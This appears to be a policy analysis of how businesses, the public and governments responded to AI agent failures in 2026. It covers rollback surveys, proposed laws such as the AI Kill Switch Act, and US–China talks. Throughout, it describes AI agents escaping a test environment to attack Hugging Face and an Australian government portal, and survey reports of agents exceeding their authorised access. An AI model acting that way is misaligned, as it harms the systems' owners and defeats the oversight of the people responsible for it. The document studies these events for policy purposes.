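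The ransomware attack described on CNN would be a more serious case if someone confirmed it, because the victim reportedly lost the use of its entire file system. The attack lasted 14 minutes, and the company took about four and a half hours to notice it. But such an attack would not necessarily turn companies against autonomous AI. Security staff are unlikely to stop an attack that fast, so the victim's competitors might well buy defensive agents and let them act without waiting for approval.

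## Surveys of organisations and the public after AI failures

Many large companies have had to withdraw an AI agent that dealt with their customers, but almost all of them plan to spend more on AI. Reuters described how a few banks responded to the Hugging Face attack, while surveys cover thousands of companies. However, most of these surveys predate the attack, and several of their sponsors sell a remedy for the problem they asked about.

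### How often companies withdraw an agent

A rollback is an organisation's withdrawal of a particular AI deployment after launch, whether or not anything replaces it. In January and February 2026, Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, asked about rollbacks in a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. It announced that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down an AI agent that communicated with customers (Sinch, 2026).

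Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) reports a survey on whether a deployed agent had "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure". The most common reason was a leak of personal data, at 31%. About 21% cited false statements by the agent or a risk to the brand, and 17% cited a lack of records showing what the agent had done.

In the announcement, 74% of all enterprises had rolled back an AI agent, but in the longer account that figure covers only those that had put one into production. Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) reports that 62% of organisations had agents in production. On that basis, about 46% of all the companies surveyed had rolled one back.

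The word "ever" also matters, because a company with many agents counts as a yes if it has withdrawn any of them even once. If every company had five agents, and each agent independently had a 24% chance of being withdrawn at some point, about 75% of companies would have withdrawn at least one, even though about 76% of agents would never have been withdrawn.

Sinch's 74% rollback figure combines temporary and permanent shutdowns. A retailer that switches off its refund agent might restart a corrected version days later, buy a different agent, or give the work back to clerks for good, and all three would count as rollbacks. The survey's other answers suggest that permanent exits from AI were uncommon. 98% of enterprises were increasing their investment in AI communications, and 88% expected to have a live agent by the end of 2026. When an agent failed, 35% said the main effect was extra work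 for human staff, which Sinch describes as ending when the agent comes back online.

Some companies may have changed suppliers instead. Sinch reports that 91% of companies that had rolled back an agent had considered or were considering a new communications provider. But the figure for all companies was 86%, so a rollback made little difference, and considering a new provider doesn't mean switching to one. The question was also about the firms that carry a company's messages, which is Sinch's own business, rather than the developers of the AI models.

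### Why better monitoring may produce more rollbacks

Among companies that described their guardrails as fully mature, 81% had rolled back an agent. Sinch favours the explanation that these companies roll back agents because they notice failures that others miss.

Companies with better guardrails could have fewer failures but more rollbacks if they notice a larger share of their failures. Suppose 90% of ordinary companies have a serious failure, and 80% of those notice it and withdraw the agent. Their rollback rate is 72%. If better guardrails reduce the share with a failure to 85%, but 95% of those companies notice and withdraw the agent, the rate is about 81%.

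Some evidence suggests that companies overlook failures. In Sinch's survey, 77% of technical leaders reported a rollback, compared with 69% of business leaders, who presumably see less of what goes wrong. PPC Land (2026) repeats an account, given at a conference in August 2026, of an audit that found more than 400 AI agents at a company whose chief information officer expected about 40. A manager who doesn't know about nine tenths of the company's agents can't reliably say how many have failed.

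However, a company might have built mature guardrails because it had already suffered an embarrassing rollback, or it might have more agents and so more chances for one to fail. Sinch found that the financial services companies with the most mature guardrails were also the furthest along in deploying agents. Respondents also rated their own maturity, and a manager who has just shut down a faulty agent may well take that as proof that the controls work.

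Sinch's recommendation to invest in better communications infrastructure has weaker support. It is based largely on a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction with that infrastructure and confidence in deploying AI, the strongest among 4,656 pairs of variables. But Sinch also found that confident companies had about as many rollbacks as others, so the correlation doesn't show that better infrastructure prevents failures.

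The survey does suggest that guardrails are expensive. According to Sinch, 84% of the engineering teams working on these agents spent at least half their time on safety controls. In the retailer's example, this work would make the guardrail more expensive and so less likely to save the agent. Sinch has an interest in this figure too, because it wants companies to buy safety controls rather than build them.

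### Agents that went beyond their permissions

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), an IT research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for AI agents, and published the results in August 2026. Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* says that all the respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents, but it does not say when they were surveyed.

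An agent had acted outside its intended scope or authorised access at 65% of these organisations, according to TechInformed. This had a measurable impact, such as exposed data or financial loss, at 29% of the organisations, and another 36% caught the problem before it did material harm. Yet 46% were expanding agents across several departments, and 31% were moving prototypes into production. Since only 23% were doing neither, some of the 29% that had suffered a measurable impact must have been expanding their use of agents or preparing to.

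SecurityInfoWatch's *As Agentic AI Scales, Enterprises Face Gaps in Detection and Control* (2026) reports that 30% of agent pilots had been "paused indefinitely, discontinued or abandoned". By TechInformed's account of the EMA survey question, however, the figure is a share of respondents describing their unsuccessful pilots, not a share of all pilots. EMA asked what had happened to most of the pilots that did not reach production. Of the respondents, 19% said their organisation had paused them indefinitely, 12% said it had discontinued or abandoned them, and another 12% said it had started again from scratch. The share of all pilots that ended could be much smaller than 30%, so the figure is weaker evidence of retreat than the article's wording suggests.

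Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), commissioned by another security company, Zenity, found that agents had exceeded their permissions at 53% of organisations. 24x7 describes a survey by Apono, which sells access controls, where 98% of security leaders said that security concerns had slowed agent projects, added review steps or reduced their scope. These effects are delays and guardrails, and the question is so broad that one extra review would be enough for a yes.

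### Withdrawal over cost and withdrawal over harm

Companies also cut back on AI agents that have not failed but cost too much. KPMG's *Global AI Pulse Q2 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,145 senior leaders in 20 countries between April 28 and May 25. It asked whether their organisation had questioned, delayed or scaled back AI agents because expected costs had begun to outweigh the value. PPC Land reports that 24% had scaled back or narrowed a deployment, 25% had delayed or paused further rollout, and 22% had questioned a deployment without changing course.

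The figures from Sinch and KPMG can't show whether harm or cost causes more withdrawals, because Sinch asked only about governance failures and KPMG asked only about costs. The same company could also appear in both totals, for example if it withdrew one agent that leaked data and narrowed the scope of another that was too expensive.

The wording of the question also affects how large the cost problem looks. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a report by the consulting firm McKinsey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) found that only about 20% of respondents' organisations had limited their use of AI because of operating costs. About one in ten had limited their use of agents in particular. McKinsey and KPMG ran their surveys at nearly the same time, but McKinsey asked about limits on existing use, whereas KPMG also counted delayed expansion.

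Surveys that allow for several causes of stalled AI pilots suggest that the causes often overlap. EMA found that security was a major factor in 48.5% of stalled pilots, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*. In ITPro's *The AI rollback nobody wants to talk about* (2026), Anushree Verma, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, attributes failed pilots to a combination of unclear value, rising costs and weak risk controls. She expects companies to cut some AI projects but not to abandon AI. Gartner predicted in 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027 for these three reasons, as CIO Dive reported. If that happens, people may be tempted to attribute the cancellations to a recent accident instead.

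High running costs make a company more likely to give up an agent after an accident elsewhere. In the retailer's example, the agent was worth $2m a year. If running costs cut this to $0.5m, an unguarded agent would be worth keeping only while the yearly risk of failure was below 2.5%, and a guarded one only while it was below 4%. If one failure at another company raised the estimated risk to 3.9%, even the guarded agent would barely be worth keeping. A retailer that gave it up would probably say the accident was the reason, although it would have kept an agent that was cheaper to run.

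### Adoption shares and what counts as an agent

McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people between May 4 and June 8, 2026. Among respondents at organisations with revenue of at least $1 billion, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. McKinsey defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow autonomously. That definition describes what the software can do, so a company whose clerks approve every action could still say it was scaling agents.

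Smaller companies may be more cautious or have less to gain. McKinsey's fieldwork ended before the attack on Hugging Face, so their flat share does not look like a reaction to that attack. But it means that competitive pressure had not led every kind of company to expand its use of agents.

US Census Bureau figures also show growth in AI use. The bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI, and the share answering yes rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. The bureau has no commercial interest in the result, and its survey includes small firms that consultants rarely ask. However, the question covers any use of AI, so it doesn't distinguish a shop that writes its advertisements with a chatbot from one whose AI agent pays refunds.

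KPMG's quarterly survey of large American companies is the only one of these series that shows a sharp fall. The share of companies that had deployed agents rose from 11% in the first quarter of 2025 to 33% in the second, according to CIO Dive. KPMG's *Agent Deployment Accelerates as Organizations Build Confidence Through Early Wins* (2025) reported 42% for the third quarter. KPMG's *AI at Scale* reported in January 2026 that the share had fallen to 26% in the fourth.

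The fall was probably too large to be chance. KPMG gives a sample of 130 leaders for both of those quarters, which would make the margin of error on the change about 11 points, although its data tables for the fourth quarter add up to 305. KPMG attributes the fall to companies preparing their agents for wider use and adopting stricter ideas of what a true agent is. KPMG advises companies that deploy AI, so it has a reason to prefer that explanation to the possibility that companies were pulling back from agents.

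The next results support KPMG. *AI Investment and Agent Deployment Hold Steady Amid Growing Focus on Pragmatism* (KPMG, 2026) puts the share at 55% in the first quarter of 2026 and 53% in the second. The definition or the mix of respondents probably changed, since it is hard to believe that about a sixth of large companies gave up their agents in the autumn and that even more installed them by the spring. ITPro (2026) reports a similar problem in research by Forrester, where three quarters of enterprise leaders said they were adopting agents but only a small minority used anything more than "agentish" chatbots in their operations. A fall of 16 points after a real accident would therefore be weak evidence of a retreat unless a second survey showed it too.

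Companies don't seem to need much trust in agents to deploy them, and if trust is already low, a failure can reduce it less. In Fortune, Lichtenberg (2025) describes a July 2025 survey of 603 business and technology leaders by Harvard Business Review Analytic Services. Amazon Web Services and the automation company Workato, which both sell tools for agents, sponsored the survey. Only 6% of companies fully trusted agents to run core processes on their own, and 39% restricted agents to supervised or less important work, but 86% expected investment in agents to grow over the next two years.

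Organisations' expectations about AI can be badly wrong. In McKinsey's 2025 survey, 32% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce within a year, but in 2026 only 14% said that it had. Stated plans to invest more in AI may be unreliable too.

### Surveys from before and after July 2026

The table shows which surveys could have recorded a reaction to the attack on Hugging Face.

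| Survey | Sponsor's interest | Respondents | Fieldwork | Could show a reaction to the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard Business Review Analytic Services | Sponsors sell automation and cloud services | 603 leaders worldwide | July 2025 | No |
| Sinch | Sells communications infrastructure | 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries | January–February 2026 | No |
| KPMG, global | Sells advice on AI | 2,145 leaders in 20 countries | April 28–May 25, 2026 | No |
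| Tinkoff and colleagues | McKinsey sells advice on AI | 1,719 people at all levels | May 4–June 8, 2026 | No |
| US Census Bureau | None | Large sample of American businesses | November 2025–July 2026 | Barely |
| EMA | Cequence Security sells protection for agents | 202 IT and security leaders | Published August 2026 | Uncertain |
| KPMG, US third quarter | Sells advice on AI | Leaders at large American companies | Published September 2026 | Possibly |

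KPMG's American survey for the third quarter is the most promising. The share of organisations deploying agents rose from 53% to 62%, and the share of leaders confident they could manage AI risks at scale rose from 57% to 73%. Neither change suggests that the July attack frightened large companies. But KPMG gave no fieldwork dates, so some leaders may have answered before news of the attack. It also describes the 62% both as companies deploying agents and as companies "building, testing, or deploying" them, which is a much broader category.

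In the same survey, 49% of organisations had defined high-risk situations in which AI may not make decisions on its own. This may have little to do with July either, because KPMG had already found in late 2025 that nearly half of companies required a person to take part in high-risk workflows. Between the second and third quarters of 2025, the share of leaders adding human review because they lacked trust in agents had also risen, from 45% to over 60%, as the share deploying agents rose from 33% to 42%.

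### Public concern and everyday use

American employees' resistance to AI agents grew before the attack, according to their managers. In KPMG's American survey, reported resistance rose from 5% in the first quarter of 2026 to 20% in the second, and trust and ethics were among the main reasons. Companies barely changed their use of agents over the same period. Worldwide, resistance fell to 14%, so the American increase did not reflect a general loss of faith in AI.

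In longer-running polls of the American public, concern about AI jumped around the time ChatGPT appeared, then stayed high while the share who had ever used ChatGPT nearly doubled. The Pew Research Center found that the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, and was 50% in June 2025. Pew also found that the share who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in mid-2023 to 34% in early 2025.

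The number of people who have ever used ChatGPT can hardly fall, because it includes people who gave it up in disgust. OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion weekly users is better evidence of current use, but it doesn't show how many people use agents.

Many people who use AI also want limits on it. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Support for a halt depends more on what would be halted. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled 2,000 American adults and found that 64% thought developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait until it was proven safe and controllable. A person could hold that view and still be happy for a shop's AI agent to pay refunds.

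These polls predate the attack on Hugging Face, so they can't show whether it changed anyone's mind. They do show that 80% of Americans already supported safety rules. Even a frightening accident could not raise that share much, though it could make people care more about the issue when they vote. AI agents could spread despite public concern, as driverless taxis did, because a company that deploys an agent doesn't need the approval of people who never buy from it.

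## How governments respond to warning shots

After the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, American politicians proposed audits, reporting requirements and a power to shut models down, and the White House agreed to discuss AI incidents with China. None of these measures would make ordinary businesses stop using AI agents, and in early December Congress was still arguing about its bills. A well-known theory of how laws pass helps explain this pattern, although it also allows for a harsher response to a worse event.

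### Why a crisis favours measures already drafted

After a disaster, a government can pass within weeks a law that opponents had blocked for years. The political scientist John Kingdon called this kind of opportunity a policy window. In his account, a window opens when people recognise a problem, someone has a workable solution ready, and the politics are favourable, all at the same time. The politics may become favourable because the public mood has changed or new leaders have taken office. Windows are usually short, so they favour people who already have a proposal and can present it as the answer to the latest problem.

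The treaty that protects the ozone layer is a good example. Scientists warned in 1974 that certain industrial chemicals were destroying ozone, and the chemical industry held off regulation for ten years. When researchers found a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, the United Nations already had a framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. Governments agreed on the treaty, the Montreal Protocol, two years later.

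The proposal a government passes after a warning shot may have little to do with the event. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which some American officials had already wanted to do. This example comes from *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that opposes building superintelligence.

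Something similar may be happening with AI chips. In November 2026, a scandal over links between the chief executive of the chip company Nvidia and a suspected Chinese spy increased support for limits on chip sales to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress already had four bills on the subject and tried to attach parts of them to the annual defence bill. The AI restriction that seemed closest to passing that month therefore owed its momentum to a spying scandal rather than a failure of autonomous AI.

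Kingdon's theory predicts that governments will respond with guardrails only if those are the policies people have already drafted. Germany could retreat from nuclear power quickly after the Fukushima accident because it already had a plan to do so. For AI, most available proposals are guardrails. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) lists the leading ideas in Congress as federal safety standards, independent testing, compulsory incident reports, transparency rules and, for some members, a kill switch. These ideas probably have fewer opponents than a ban because they let businesses keep the agents they already use.

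### Eight tests for a warning shot

In 2026, researchers who want an immediate halt to frontier AI development proposed eight criteria for a successful warning shot, meaning one that leads to effective action against superintelligence. The event must be likely, vivid, sudden and unexpected, and it must come early enough for governments to act. People must believe that AI caused it and turn against further AI development, and someone must have a suitable policy ready.

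The researchers applied their criteria to pandemics, military AI and cyberattacks on essential services. They did not grade the Hugging Face attack, and the grades in this table are not theirs.

| Criterion | Grade for the Hugging Face attack | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Pass | It happened |
| Early enough | Pass | Developers could still stop their agents and pause training |
| Vivid | Fail | It injured nobody and barely affected daily life |
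| Sudden | Uncertain | The attack lasted days, but similar incidents kept coming to light for months |
| Unexpected | Uncertain | It surprised many people, but specialists had long discussed AI escaping its restrictions |
| Attributed to AI | Pass | OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible |
| Turns people against AI development | Uncertain | Some politicians wanted a ban, but demand for AI kept growing |
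| Policy ready | Pass for guardrails, uncertain for a halt | Congress had drafts on oversight, while a halt had much less support |

Two earlier cyberattacks show why vividness matters. In 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but the attack made little lasting impression outside the security profession. In 2021, criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which supplies fuel to the southeastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company stopped pumping, and drivers queued to panic-buy petrol. The attack on Hugging Face was technically remarkable but caused no similar public disruption.

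Nobody has tested the criteria against a large set of past events, and they don't specify how many of them an event has to meet. They also set a very high standard for success, because an event that fails to bring about a halt can still produce guardrails, as the first bill after the July attack suggests.

An event can also influence legislators without harming anyone. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that three senators from both parties were working on an AI safety bill in September. People familiar with their talks said the main motive was a researcher's resignation from Anthropic. The attack may have made the senators more receptive, but the resignation gave them one person's account.

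### When a failure leads to more AI

A disaster can persuade people that they need better AI. If Anyone Builds It gives the example of a terrorist who creates a biological weapon with an AI's help. Developers might respond that they must hurry to build AI that can defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the AI into helping, developers might say that the AI was too stupid to notice and that the next one should be cleverer.

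This argument is already part of American policy. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. After disrupting a hacking campaign in 2025 in which its own model had done most of the hacking, Anthropic made a related argument that the abilities that made the model useful to the attackers also made it crucial for defence.

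The retailer's example shows how this can be reasonable. Suppose the retailer has an agent that defends its computers, with the same $2m yearly benefit, 2% risk and $20m potential loss as the refund agent. An AI attack on another company raises the estimated risk to 3.9%, but it also makes fast defence more valuable, raising the benefit to $3m. After subtracting expected losses, the agent is now worth about $2.2m a year, up from $1.6m before the attack, so the retailer has more reason to use it.

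Armies may also respond to failures by adopting more AI. Ukraine credits ground robots with reducing its casualties, and a country that sees an enemy's machines win a battle will probably want its own. But if AI attacks kept disrupting essential services despite AI defences, people could lose patience with the argument that more AI would protect them.

### Whether a disaster would be enough

Hinton hopes that a disaster might make world leaders pay attention, and many people in AI policy think governments will do little without one. Their view is reasonable because an accident has victims, while the danger from future AI is abstract. Governments have also often acted after people died, as with the rules on boilers and aircraft.

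Other campaigners answer that a disaster changes little unless people already know how to interpret it. One of them imagines an AI that manages intensive care equipment and kills thousands of patients to reduce costs and suffering. The first hospital might blame a power cut and the second a faulty update. By the time investigators found the real cause, most people would have stopped following the story, and some would not believe the finding.

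If Anyone Builds It uses the Covid-19 pandemic to make a similar point. Scientists still disagree about whether the virus escaped from a laboratory. Even a small chance that it did seems a strong reason to ban experiments that make viruses more dangerous, but by August 2025 such research was continuing largely unrestricted around the world. The comparison is useful, although the dispute over Covid's origin probably made action harder. OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so politicians did not have to settle who was responsible before acting.

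A third view is that past disasters are a poor guide to AI. Politicians could usually wait for an industrial accident before acting because their own lives were not at stake, but a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them. Governments understood the power of nuclear weapons before anyone had exploded one, and they might take AI just as seriously once they understand it. Supporters of this view also point out that concern has grown quickly since the start of 2026 without a catastrophe. They think smaller events like the Hugging Face attack, and efforts like the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, may be enough to make governments act.

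The nuclear comparison is weaker than it seems, because governments that recognised the danger of nuclear weapons still built thousands of them. After the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union both claimed to want complete nuclear disarmament but never agreed on the details. Understanding a danger does not stop a race if each side fears the other will continue.

AI executives are in much the same position. AP reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. In September he called for the industry to slow down, but Anthropic would do so only if its rivals did too. Fear alone is presumably not enough to stop development, since even the people who describe the danger most bluntly have not stopped.

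All three positions are mainly about whether governments will stop developers from building much more powerful AI. Even if governments did, businesses would still be free to use today's agents.

### What came after the attack and what was already planned

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI said that its agents were responsible for the attack. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, describes the bill as a response to the incident. The FRONTIER Act, another House bill on advanced AI, has a number only eight higher, so its sponsors must have introduced it at about the same time. But it grew out of a draft from June, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsors published that draft before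 the attack, so the bill's introduction date alone would wrongly suggest that it began as a reaction.

Several state measures also predate the attack. California legislators introduced SB 813, on independent verification of AI systems, and AB 1405, on AI auditors, in February 2025. Illinois's governor signed SB 315, another set of AI guardrails, before the attack. The attack may have helped the California bills, but it did not prompt them.

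| Measure | Origin | Main effect | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | February 2025 | Independent verification and auditing | Guardrails |
| California's ban on firing decisions made by AI alone | Earlier bill vetoed in October 2025 | A person must take part in the decision | Retreat in one use |
| FRONTIER Act | Draft from June 2026 | Federal oversight of advanced AI | Guardrail |
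| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Summer 2026 | Collects evidence | Neither so far |
| AI Kill Switch Act | July 23 | Power to slow or shut down the largest systems | Guardrail; a pause if officials use it |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | September | Ban on superintelligence and pause in advanced research | Halt to development, not to use |
| US–China incident channel | September 25 | Warnings about incidents | Guardrail |
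| White House accord | September 29 | Voluntary controls and audits | Guardrail |
| US–China understanding on military AI | November | People take part in major military decisions | Limit on autonomy in one use |

California's rule on firing is the clearest retreat in the table, because employers can no longer leave that decision entirely to software. But the rule is meant to protect workers, and the earlier veto shows that legislators wanted one long before the Hugging Face attack. Managers could also approve the software's choices without reviewing them.

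### A kill switch that might miss the next Hugging Face

The AI Kill Switch Act would require covered companies to keep the ability to stop their systems and to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train. A company that offers such a system to others is covered only if it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous year.

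The attack that prompted the bill might fall outside it. Broadband Breakfast points out that an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing and that the bill covers systems offered to other people. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and ran mainly on a model the company did not intend to release. The revenue condition could also exclude new models, because a model released this year would have no earnings from last year if the condition applies to each model separately. Developers that give their models away might also be exempt, which would leave out some open-weight models.

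The fines are also small for the largest companies. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. OpenAI's annualised revenue was more than $40 billion in August, or about $110 million a day, so it could pay the fine with less than a fifth of its revenue. Defying the government would still be risky, but the fine alone might not stop a company that expected to lose its customers during a shutdown.

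If officials succeeded in shutting down a model, they could stop many of the agents that depend on it at once. A retailer could lose a refund agent that had never failed because the same model had caused an incident elsewhere. Anthropic's 18-day suspension of Fable 5 showed that customers can often switch to another model, but switching would be harder if officials shut down several models with the same flaw.

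Incident reporting also depends on companies noticing their incidents. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 public AI failures from 2020 to 2026 and found that people outside the organisation had detected 95% of them. They found no evidence of a formal report for 83% of the incidents serious enough to fall under the EU's reporting rule. Many of these companies had no duty to report at the time, because the EU adopted its AI law only in June 2024. Outsiders probably detect less than 95% of all failures, because those that a company finds and fixes quietly are less likely to reach a public database.

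The same study found a recall, suspension or removal in 57.5% of the incidents, usually after the harm had occurred and outsiders had applied pressure. This suggests companies often withdraw a faulty system without a new law. But the researchers identified withdrawals by searching reports for words such as "shutdown", so a one-day suspension could count the same as a permanent removal.

### Voluntary promises and official inquiries

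On September 29, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. Robles's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (2026) reports that Vice President Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. However, AP notes that the accord left open the possibility of later regulation.

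The accord became somewhat more specific in December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by January 31, 2027, and will "aim" to have independent board committees review their compliance by the same date. These measures are useful if the companies adopt them. But AI companies that break the accord face no loss comparable to that of nuclear operators, who lose their insurance if they leave their industry's inspection body.

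In mid-October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The inquiry had become public two weeks earlier, amid scrutiny of security incidents that companies had not previously disclosed, as Walker reported in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (2026). It is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack prompted the inquiry, because OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack in July and CBS News says only that the FTC launched the inquiry in the summer.

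European Union officials have also requested information. These requests don't restrict developers by themselves, but they can provide evidence for later penalties. A lawsuit could have a more direct effect. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October for allegedly violating consumer protection laws, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. If the attorneys general win, developers may expect future failures to cost more, which would raise L in the earlier model and make guardrails more attractive.

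Trump has resisted calls to slow AI down. He regards AI as important for competition with other countries and for the stock market. His Super Intelligence Force, announced in October, is meant to coordinate government work on AI and consult companies and the public. Trump's opposition is probably the main reason there was still no federal law by December, even though the problem was recognised and several bills were finished.

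### Talks with China

Past crises seem to lead to international agreements when five conditions hold: an institution that can bring governments together already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments have compatible interests, and a solution is available. Chernobyl met these conditions, and governments agreed on two treaties within five months. After Covid-19, countries argued about the virus's origin and competed for vaccines. They took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty, which has no direct means of enforcement and does not include the United States. Because the conditions come from a few famous cases and overlap considerably, they are more useful as a checklist than for predicting whether a crisis will lead to an agreement.

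The AI incidents of 2026 met some of the conditions for a government response. OpenAI admitted responsibility, and the harm crossed borders because its agents also broke into an Australian government data portal. Governments also had a familiar solution available, a hotline like the one the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. But AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which drafted the treaties after Chernobyl, and the United States and China are competing to build the most powerful systems.

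In September, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for AI incidents and to hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House says "super intelligence" where China says "AI". Like the notification treaty after Chernobyl, the channel should help governments warn each other, but it doesn't restrict the technology.

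A warning between the US and China could prevent a much worse disaster. If an American company's agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, Beijing might think the US government had ordered the attack. A researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* says it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it had not ordered such an attack. An investor also quoted there says the value of a channel for such warnings depends on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

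Trump's position shifted in November, though it is hard to say how far. Reuters' *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) says that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. On November 19, he told a summit of Pacific countries that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of AI, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. The next day he announced that he and President Xi would establish "joint guardrails".

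KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that Trump gave no details of these guardrails. It adds that growing technology outages in the United States had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. The outages may have influenced him, but it isn't clear that AI caused them.

Bessent described one agreement more definitely, saying that both leaders wanted a person involved before any major military operation and that AI should not be autonomous in such cases. This would limit autonomous AI in only one use, and how much would depend on what counts as "major". It may also change little for the two armies, if neither planned to let AI start a major operation. By contrast, a retailer's refund agent already acts alone and would lose most of its value under such a rule.

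### A new Congress in 2027

The politics will be more favourable to AI laws from January, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress. In one exit poll from the November elections, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. These measures may slow the growth of computing power, but they should not count as a reaction to rogue agents, because many of their supporters were worried about electricity, water and noise.

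The Democrats will still need Republican help. They will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, by Lau and colleagues' count. If every member voted, overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. With only those seats, the Democrats would need 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat voted to override. A law Trump was willing to sign would be far easier to pass, and he seems more likely to accept audits or incident reports than a halt.

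Democrats also disagree with potential allies about state laws. The original FRONTIER Act would have prevented states from adding their own duties on audits, transparency and incident reports. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, now wants to override only weaker state laws, but her Republican co-sponsor has not agreed to the changes. Some future committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI committee because it would take work away from them. Disputes like these can last until the chance to pass a law is gone, even when most legislators want to act.

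States may act first, since Democrats also gained full control of six more state governments. Nat Purser, of an institute that supports compulsory AI audits, told AP that state laws were putting pressure on Congress and that she was more hopeful about federal rules than a year earlier. A company that faces thirty different state laws may well prefer one federal law, as boiler manufacturers came to prefer a common code.

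Some politicians and campaigners are now preparing for the next incident. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus, which plans to investigate failures quickly and advise Congress on how to respond. A group of business leaders has proposed giving the government authority to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models. In December, Irreplaceable, a campaign modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, began spending at least $1 million to call for a halt to all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, expects that once resistance to regulation weakens, it will "break dramatically".

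If he is right, the next serious failure could lead to much stricter laws than the Hugging Face attack did, because more bills would be ready. Those laws would probably fall mainly on developers. None of the leading proposals in Congress would require ordinary businesses to return to human approval. To impose that requirement, legislators would have to write the rules, define which agents they covered and find a way to enforce them before public attention moved on.
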